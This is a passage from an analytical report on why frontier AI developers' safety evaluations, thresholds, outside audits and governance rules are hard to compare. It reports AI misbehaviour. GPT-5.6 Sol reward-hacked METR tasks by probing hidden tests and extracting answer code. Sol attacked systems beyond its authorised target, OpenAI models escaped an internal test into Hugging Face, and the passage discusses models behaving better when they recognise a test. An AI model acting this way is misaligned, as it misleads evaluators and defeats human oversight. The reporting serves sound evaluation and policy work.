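- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the set of known browser flaws that CAISI also uses.
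- OpenAI worried that Astra had seen those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws along the way. The text of the post gives no success rates.
- In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

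These results are alarming, and OpenAI was probably right to act on them. But they do not quite match the definition, which requires exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". The post describes success against one browser and one operating system, and does not explain how OpenAI got from these to "many". It also paraphrases "without human intervention" as "without a person guiding each step". A model that needs an expert to choose the target and set up the tools would satisfy the paraphrase but perhaps not the original. OpenAI interpreted its rule cautiously here, but it could also have interpreted it less cautiously, and an outsider with only the framework could not have called that a violation.

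The labels also rest on different standards of proof. In February, OpenAI treated a model as High while planning as if each new model might be High. It designated Astra Critical only after more than three weeks of further tests, though it tightened its controls as soon as it had doubts. "Likely crossed", as applied to Mythos Preview and CB-1, implies a standard between these two. A table listing the three models under "threshold reached" would therefore group a precautionary classification with a finding and a judgement of probability.

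ExploitBench scores don't depend on the developers' definitions, but they are still hard to compare because different organizations ran the tests. Mythos Preview scored 57% in CAISI's tests. Astra's 100% is OpenAI's own measurement, made with access to cyber abilities that ordinary users don't get. Part of the gap may come from differences in the software, the time limits or the number of attempts. The newer test suggests that Astra may still be far better at this kind of attack, but the size of its lead over Anthropic's model is unknown.

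### How test conditions change a score

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, provides the best example of a result that depends on a scoring choice. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic harness. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

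METR could treat these attempts as failures, as successes, or as if they had never happened:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks |

The figures range from about a day and a half of human work to nearly seven weeks. METR considers none of them a robust measurement.

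An invented example shows why the choice matters. Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks, solving six honestly, failing eight and cheating on six. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 6/20, or 30%. If it counts as success, the rate is 12/20, or 60%. Discarding the six attempts gives 6/14, or about 43%. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so tasks of this length are beyond the model's horizon under the first rule and within it under the second. Discarding cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate has such a wide interval.

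Each way of scoring cheats makes sense for a different purpose. A company that wants to use the model for programming should count a cheat as a failure, since it didn't get the program it asked for. Someone worried about hacking might find the cheats more impressive than the honest work, because finding a way into hidden files is close to the ability they fear. METR adds that prompts and the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Two developers could therefore follow the same scoring rule and still have different amounts of cheating to score.

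METR had to rely on other evidence to conclude that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It used the long-term trend in AI abilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. The conclusion seems reasonable, but the number most readers would look for contributed little to it.

The harness can matter as much as the scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3 tests general ability, not danger, using unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another called the Provider Adapter. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations,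 using features OpenAI designed for its own models.

The two headline scores also used different reasoning settings. Astra scored 62.7% at maximum effort in one harness and 99.9% at a lower setting, "high", in the other. With both harnesses at maximum effort, it scored 62.7% and 98.6%. At low effort, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%, a gap of more than 80 points on the same games. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

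Almost nobody reads such a footnote when the result is good. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces how a comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol spread through the press, including The Next Web's own launch coverage. Only the 7.8% came from the standard harness. Using that harness for both models cuts Astra's lead from 92 points to a still very large 55. A journalist could find and correct the mistake because ARC Prize had published both results with labels. If OpenAI or ARC Prize had published only the 99.9%, no outsider could have done so.

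A shared harness, like a shared prompt, can also suit some models badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued in July that the standard harness held back GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had an interest in a better score, but its objection was reasonable, and ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. The standard harness is the better starting point for ranking developers, but the higher score matters more for deciding whether a model is dangerous, since an attacker can use the same features as everyone else. OpenAI's framework accordingly calls for tests with the best software available and a version of the model that almost never refuses.

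Even a single developer's figures can be hard to reconcile. OpenAI reported on 1 September that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests modelled on the Hugging Face break-in. In its launch post for Astra, OpenAI reported that Sol, also without those safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in an evaluation informed by the same incident. The figures may come from different sets of tasks, or one may count attempts and the other something narrower. The discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion about Astra, which scored zero in both, but anyone comparing Sol with another company's model would need to know which figure to use.

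### What a comparison requires

To compare two developers' results, a reader would need to know:

- the exact model version, and which safeguards were on
- the kind of attacker and the severity of harm in the definition, and the older tools that serve as a baseline
- the harness, the reasoning effort, the number of attempts and the limits on time or tokens
- how the testers scored cheating, refusals and partial success
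- which results would have led the developer to the opposite conclusion, and whether it had fixed these in advance
- which version of the framework applied on the day of the decision

Most of this could fit in half a page of a system card, and the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues already covers much of it for chemistry and biology.

A single shared measure would be simpler. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, describes OpenAI's proposal to base common limits on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model divides a text into N tokens and gives each token that actually comes next a probability pᵢ, then

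perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A lower perplexity means better prediction. The measure takes little compute, and it doesn't require anyone to agree on what a dangerous hacking task looks like. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that values are hard to compare between laboratories. One well-known reason is that developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give a passage the same overall probability, so that the natural logarithms of the token probabilities add up to −2,600 for both. If the first model splits the passage into 1,300 tokens, its perplexity is exp(2), or about 7.4. If the second splits it into 1,600, its perplexity is exp(1.625), or about 5.1. The second model appears better even though both predicted the passage equally well.

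Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this problem, but the laboratories would still have to use the same text and make sure that no model had trained on it. Pachocki also acknowledges that perplexity misses improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning, which account for much of what recent models can do. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

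OpenAI wants the criteria for the first limit to focus on whether people can still monitor a model. This would also need a common test. OpenAI admits in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this unflattering result, but the result does not show whether Astra is harder to monitor than a competitor's model.

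The developers have the same trouble comparing themselves with one another. InfoCom reports that OpenAI complained of having to decide on a costly pause without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic promises to match its competitors' precautions under certain conditions, but warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether those conditions hold. Some of the developers' promises therefore cannot work unless their reports can be compared.

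### Scoring the disclosure itself

Several groups have tried to measure how much developers disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published in December 2025 by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including ones on training data, computing power and the use of models after release. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

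Part of the fall occurred because the researchers had made the indicators harder to meet and added companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI, so it is not a clean measure of declining openness. A high score also provides little information about dangerous abilities. IBM disclosed far more about its models than OpenAI or Anthropic did, but most of the indicators are unrelated to the quality of bioweapons tests. A developer could earn most of the points by describing its training data very well, even if it had run no biological tests.

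The AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, relies more on judgement. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five grades in the D range. These grades depend on the experts as well as the evidence. The C+ that Anthropic and OpenAI share does not mean that High and CB-1 are the same level, or that the two companies' models are equally safe. The panel also graded a promise that Anthropic dropped when it rewrote its framework two months after the edition came out.

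The reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues is narrower than either index, which makes it more useful here. It covers individual tests, so a reader could use it to find out why two similar labels conflict, although even a full score would not show that the test was good.

### Developers' changes to their own rules

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has issued eight more since, five of them in 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the 2023 version as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The largest change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 split that commitment into plans that the company expects to carry out regardless of what its competitors do, and recommendations for the whole industry that it "cannot commit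 to following" alone.

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses influence and the ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument that applies to almost any safety promise one competitor makes alone. Anthropic admits that the situation had not yet arisen when it changed the policy, but it gave up the unconditional promise because it thought the promise would probably become harmful.

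Anthropic's remaining commitments are conditional. If it has a model above the threshold for automating AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development or release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all the competitors above that threshold have strong safety measures and its own are worse. Neither promise is tied to CB-1 or CB-2, so a model crossing CB-2 would not by itself require a delay, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

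OpenAI also has a clause about competitors, which lets it lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, admit the change publicly, and stay more protective than the competitor. On paper this is stricter than Anthropic's arrangement, because the default is to keep the safeguard. But much depends on whether the risk has increased, which OpenAI decides for itself.

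Many of the smaller changes loosened a rule or made it less exact. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement for a reasoned case that a model was far enough from a threshold. It also lengthened the interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six and dropped a numerical safety margin for its tests. In May 2025 it narrowed the group of insiders its security standard had to protect against. The company explained each change. It said, for example, that fixed tests can miss new risks or raise false alarms, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. This is probably true, but without a fixed limit to check scores against, outsiders can only argue about whether a case was persuasive.

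OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes new "safety cases", a term that normally means structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company also says that it requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its standards. OpenAI stopped this release even though its rules had become less mechanical, so looser wording does not always lead to looser conduct.

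Other changes tightened the rules. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to demand an outside review of its risk reports. Anthropic publishes these broad assessments every three to six months, and since July it has had to disclose every redaction in them, at least in general terms. But the July update also reduced the number of staff guaranteed to see a fully unredacted report, from everyone with ordinary clearance to at least 200 people.

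The May 2026 revision of CB-2 is harder to classify. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that the earlier text focused on assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the new text, a model meets the threshold only if it can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a weapon. A model could help a good team considerably without meeting that standard, so the revision seems to raise the threshold, though Anthropic calls it a clarification. The new wording took effect two weeks before the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Such timing makes people suspicious of rules that a company writes for itself, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic moved the threshold to suit those models.

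OpenAI's framework faced a similar test in August. In the 2025 text, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and that it would halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Eleven days after the first warning about Astra, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which said that the company "will evolve" the framework. Two weeks later, it designated Astra Critical under the 2025 definition.

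OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, and suspended activities with Astra that did not meet new security controls. Work that met the controls continued. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the new monitoring at about 20% of computing overhead, so these were more than token measures. Whether they amounted to the promised halt depends on when the new controls became good enough for a Critical model. OpenAI decided that itself, and its framework does not define "sufficiently minimize" in measurable terms.

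Critics can use this record to argue that a self-set standard binds a company only until it becomes burdensome. But they have the record because Anthropic keeps a change log and anyone can compare the versions. Publication has also led to corrections. In April 2026, five weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic changed two passages that readers had found unclear. One change made explicit that the company might pause development even when none of its conditional commitments applied. Outsiders cannot scrutinize the White House framework in the same way. If officials changed its definition of a covered model, only the companies they chose to tell would know.

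The reply is right but incomplete, because publishing a change doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice it. Google DeepMind released version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026, and according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, it was the only version without a press release. The company instead described the new version, which adds "Tracked Capability Levels", in a section at the end of a post from the previous September (Google DeepMind, 2025). A reader who checked the company's news for April would easily have missed it. Even when people notice a change, it has no consequences for the company unless customers, staff, investors or a government care enough to react.

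More seriously, a company can loosen a standard without changing its wording. It could interpret "significantly help", "many hardened systems" and "sufficiently minimize" more loosely next year than it does now, and a change log would not record the shift. Publishing standards may even encourage such vague wording, since it helps a company avoid embarrassing revisions when it expects critics to compare versions.

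OpenAI already sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance. These are levels of performance that suggest a model may have reached High or Critical. The framework does not list them, but publishing them with each system card would be a partial remedy. The model would already be released and could no longer be trained towards them, and readers could see whether the threshold for High had changed from one year to the next, for example from 60% to 80%.

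## Outside evaluators and the White House accord

A developer that publishes its thresholds still decides for itself whether a model has reached one. To make these judgements more credible, the big developers let third-party evaluators, organisations outside both the company and the government, test their models or review their safety work. The head of the nonprofit Fathom told NPR that only a few dozen such organisations exist worldwide. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), what evaluators can tell the public depends largely on their contracts with developers, which outsiders rarely get to read.

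### What the contracts allow

OpenAI has provided the best public view of these contracts, publishing excerpts from some of its own in November 2025. It says outside assessment takes three forms. In an independent evaluation, the outside team chooses its own methods. In a methodology review, outsiders check tests that the company ran. OpenAI chose a review for its open-weight gpt-oss models because the test involved retraining the model to be as dangerous as possible, and few outsiders have the computing power for that. OpenAI changed the final procedure on the reviewers' advice and explained why it had turned down some of their recommendations. In expert probing, specialists try their own scenarios and fill in a survey on how much the model helped.

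By default, evaluators get a version of the model that is close to the public one. OpenAI gives some of them more access, such as to a model that answers any request, however harmful. For GPT-5, several could read the model's written reasoning and look for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Such access is rare across the industry. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most evaluators could use only what any customer could.

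OpenAI offers all its outside evaluators compensation, either money or free use of its models, and some decline it. The company says compensation never depends on the result. This policy removes the most direct conflict of interest, but an evaluator may still want the company to invite it back.

The publication terms are stricter than the payment terms. The excerpts allow an evaluator to publish research based on its work only after OpenAI has approved the text in writing. OpenAI describes this as a review for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clause doesn't limit the grounds for refusal. If a company with this power approved three reassuring reports and blocked a worrying fourth, the public would see three evaluators in agreement. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has done this. But its definition of confidential information includes the terms of the agreement,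 so an evaluator whose report OpenAI blocked might not be free to explain why it hadn't published.

Other excerpts soften these terms. Confidentiality lapses after two years, except for trade secrets, and one clause exempts academic publications whose results come from a version of the model that the public can use. That clause may not help pre-release testers much, because they often work on an earlier snapshot that the public never gets. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, and individual evaluators may have negotiated better terms.

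### METR and SecureBio

METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but it uses the companies' products without paying for all the computing power. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR says this arrangement and its work on unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with the companies. It also shares a building with some of their staff, and some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with AI company employees. METR says it controls its own research methods and has recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy.

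METR's report on GPT-5 shows how the approval clause works in practice. In a note on the report, METR said that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR said this was not true of any other report on its website at the time. It didn't say whether OpenAI had changed anything, but the disclosure lets readers keep that possibility in mind when they read the report.

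SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether models can help with dangerous biology, has published its terms for working with developers. It asks some companies to cover its costs and takes nothing from others, and every public report states which arrangement applied. SecureBio chooses the methods and writes the conclusions. Developers see a report before publication and can flag confidential business information for removal, but they cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable. If SecureBio redacts something, it says whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions. Where disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own report alongside the developer's so that the company cannot quote its findings out of context.

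These terms are hard to reconcile with the OpenAI excerpts, although SecureBio has tested several OpenAI models before release. Perhaps SecureBio negotiated a different contract, or perhaps OpenAI can block its reports but chooses not to. The published reports would be the same in either case until SecureBio found something that OpenAI badly wanted to hide.

SecureBio also protects its questions. It keeps some tasks entirely private and checks whether models do worse on them than on shared tasks. For its other private tests, it gives developers only overall scores and no solutions, and it forbids them to train on any of the test material.

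SecureBio had good terms on paper but too little time with GPT-6 Astra. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to five business days but SecureBio got four. According to the standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio had already narrowed its assessment to fit. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blames the companies' bargaining power, which he says lets them almost dictate terms. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

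### The FrontierMath dispute

The clearest case of hidden terms damaging a result is FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI launched in November 2024. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. Epoch disclosed the same day, in a revision of its paper, that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

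In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known of OpenAI's involvement. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI also had access to a large part of the problems and solutions, and had given only a verbal promise not to train on them.

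Nobody produced evidence that OpenAI had broken the promise. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he personally believed the score, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model itself. Epoch planned to do so with about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI did not have. A test of that size can reveal that a model has memorised the answers, but it would probably not detect a smaller advantage. A model that solves 12 of 50 problems scores 24%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 14% to 37%. If the same model scored 30% on the shared problems, nobody could tell whether OpenAI's access to them had helped or the difference was due to chance.

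When Epoch tested the public version of o3 that April, it scored about 10%. OpenAI had probably used more computing power for its own test, and both the model and the set of problems had changed since December. These innocent explanations would have been easier to accept if the funding had been public from the start. It is not unusual for a company to pay for a benchmark, but an open contract would have let the mathematicians decide whether to take part and let readers ask about the private problems before they saw a score.

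### What developers have reason to hide

Some confidentiality is reasonable here too, since an evaluator may see trade secrets, unfixed weaknesses or material that could help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone could never be enough, because much of the important evidence is legitimately secret and takes an expert to interpret. They want auditors to see the secret evidence and publish conclusions that others can rely on.

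None of this justifies hiding who paid for an evaluation, how many days it lasted, which model version was tested or who approved the report. Even an evaluator's name might reveal a coming product before launch, but that risk ends at release. Yet these details often go unpublished. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) had to judge the independence of evaluation projects from outward signs because the contracts were private.

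### Proposed standards for evaluators and audits

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, tries to fill this gap with AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. The forum's founding members include METR, SecureBio, RAND and Transluce, and the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). According to SecureBio's summary, the standard requires evaluators to have sufficient access and time, limit their conflicts of interest, keep control of their analysis, explain their methods and protect sensitive information. Evaluators then answer a list of questions about how far they met these conditions.

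AEF-1 works mainly by embarrassing people. It could not get SecureBio 20 days with Astra, but because of AEF-1 the public knows that SecureBio got only four. It also covers only the conditions of the work, so an evaluation could meet all of them even if no one had decided what result would make a model too dangerous to release.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes independent auditing, has a more ambitious plan. In its proposal, Brundage and his colleagues call for auditors to examine a whole company, including its security, internal models and decision-making. A company can control its main product well but not an internal model with wider permissions. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from an internal test, so an audit limited to public products could have missed the danger.

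The plan grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | Typical time and access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system and some internal documents | Most of what the company states | Achievable, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; logs, decision records and staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving | By mid-2026, with investment |
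| AAL-3, high | Years; all models, systems and relevant decisions | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; surprise inspections, hardware checks and several independent teams | Very little, even if the company tries to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

A developer might claim, for example, to monitor every AI agent it runs internally. At AAL-1, the auditor might read the monitoring policy and interview the person in charge. At AAL-2, it would compare a sample of logs with the policy and ask staff whether they follow it. At AAL-3, it would watch the monitoring system continuously and could investigate any agent. At AAL-4, it would assume the developer might be faking the logs, and would check the computers themselves for activity missing from the logs.

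The level describes how confident the auditor is, so an AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and say the leading ones should reach AAL-2 soon. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. SecureBio's four days with Astra would be short even for an AAL-1 audit.

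The full audit report would go to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version. Each report would include its scope, assurance level, conclusions and reasoning. A public summary would be useful only if the auditor could stop the company from softening it, so Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

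Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to depend less on the companies they audit, citing Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors rely on a few large clients. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to fund the audit. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. Evaluators would then not rely on payment from the particular company they were assessing. But the forum is the developers' own industry body, so the evaluators' independence would depend heavily on who chose them. Brundage and colleagues would also add an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

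The AVERI proposal has several co-authors who work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, and such organisations would gain business if audits became mandatory or expected. This is a reason to want someone other than auditors to write the final standard, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

### Doubts about the science

The tests themselves would still be flawed even with more access and better contracts. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure results mean much outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, thinks the problem grows as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents, because each added part adds variation to the final result.

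Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has written that models are becoming so aware of their situation that evaluators are losing the ability to test how they behave when they believe nobody is watching. If a model behaved better because it recognised a test, its score would be misleading even if an auditor had perfect access to the test and reported the result accurately.

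The evaluators see some value in their work. Mallen says there is now fairly strong evidence that when current systems cheat on a task, they are not doing so to pursue a longer-term goal. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, considers evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has about its models' safety, but he also says transparency is "quite poor overall right now".

Independence is difficult because people with the right expertise have probably had contact with the companies during their careers, according to Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard who has also worked on nuclear safety. A rule that excluded everyone with such ties might exclude most of the people able to do the work. METR discloses its ties instead, a compromise that leaves readers to judge them.

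### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement with President Trump. It is separate from the June executive order on government testing. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

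Each signatory promised to run internal controls for monitoring its models' abilities and behaviour, especially in hacking, biology and chemistry, and for stopping the models from breaking into systems in unintended ways. It also promised that an internal team and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" would each check whether the controls work. An independent committee of the board would oversee the work, receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

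The accord's text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), sets no standard for the audit. The auditor must establish whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intended. If a company designed its monitoring to catch half of a model's attempts to leave its test environment, and it caught half, an auditor could truthfully report that the control worked. Companies promised to meet and establish standards and best practices later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also creates no common auditor and specifies no single testing method.

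The accord also contains no duty to publish. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and the public might never learn who the auditor was. The agreement sets no penalties and is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". The text leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law.

An outside review at almost any AVERI level would satisfy the accord. The external auditor could be a firm that spent three weeks reading a company's documents or several teams with years of unrestricted access. The accord does improve on most existing arrangements in one respect, because it covers a company's controls during training as well as after release. Outside evaluators have mostly tested finished or nearly finished models.

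### What the signatories have done since

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. Trump linked it to the accord, but nothing released by the next day gave it a role in enforcing the companies' promises, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. Scott Kupor, one of its vice chairs, later suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance and pursue enforcement. The accord lacks such provisions, and the idea was still under discussion. "We're not just going to sit around", Kupor said in an interview quoted by MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Democrats in Congress doubted whether a task force could replace enforceable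 safeguards.

The companies met officials on 3 December and agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters report carried as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also "aim to" have the board committees meet by the end of January. An auditor could start work a month before the company has settled the standards for the controls being audited. The auditor might usefully help write those standards, but it would then be judging rules it had helped to make. The White House statement, as reported, includes no promise to publish the standards or name the auditors.

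Anthropic had made a related promise earlier, in September, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same, but NPR described him only as interested in such a setup. Within days, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators are to have access similar to that of employees. OpenAI does not appear to have named an equivalent partner, and no findings from Accenture's work seem to be public.

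Employee-like access could let Accenture see much more than METR or SecureBio usually can. An evaluator inside the company could examine internal models during training and question the people who built them, without waiting for a snapshot a few days before launch. But Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote the company's AI tools to other firms. NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not mention this possible conflict of interest. AEF-1 would require Accenture to disclose it. The accord requires only that the auditor be "independent" and doesn't define the word, so Anthropic could probably present Accenture as its external auditor without breaking any promise.

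## Published safety frameworks under Californian and EU rules

Companies that signed the White House accord can keep their controls and audit results private. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) also lets developers write their own safety standards, but the largest developers must publish theirs and can be fined for breaking them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers also write their own frameworks under the EU's code of practice, but the full text goes to a regulator and the public may get only a summary.

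### What SB 53 makes public

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the law, which applies to anyone who trains a "frontier model", defined as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. This threshold is public, but often only the developer knows how much computing it used. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A startup with $400 million in revenue and an equally powerful model would have to publish basic facts about each release, such as its intended uses, but would not have to publish a safety framework.

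A large developer must publish a framework on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, what protections it applies as a result, how it uses outsiders to test for such risks, and how it manages models used only inside the company. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The law covers such harm only if it involves a model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, committing cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

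The company decides how precise its safety framework is. Its threshold does not have to be a number, and a sentence saying that a committee will judge whether a model is dangerous might be enough. The law does not require the company to hire an outside evaluator.

A large developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much third-party evaluators took part, if at all. A system card that contains this information counts as the report. The law doesn't require the report to describe elicitation, the harness or the scoring rule.

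Developers can still change their frameworks at any time. After a material change, a large developer has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification for it. Until it does, the rules it follows may differ from the ones on its website.

### What developers may withhold

A developer may redact these documents only when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted information for five years. If a company blacked out the number in its hacking threshold, readers would still learn that a number exists and why they can't see it. But the developer doesn't have to file the unredacted text with the state, so nobody routinely checks whether a redaction was necessary.

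Developers give other information to California's Office of Emergency Services in confidence. Large developers send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally, by default every three months. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law exempts these reports from California's public records act, so a request like the one Protect Democracy made for the federal framework would fail. From 2027 the office must give the legislature and governor an anonymised, aggregated report on the incidents each year.

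SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a federal testing agreement required a developer to keep a result secret, the developer could try to use this exception to leave the result out of its transparency report.

### The first year

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), written by thirteen people for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, examines California's law. Under the law, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies verify the companies' claims. Ten months after the law took effect, the paper still treated basic matters as choices for California to make, including which companies to cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. The writers also think California needs a stronger system of evaluators. One writer has since joined Anthropic,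 another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI, all of which have an interest in what California decides.

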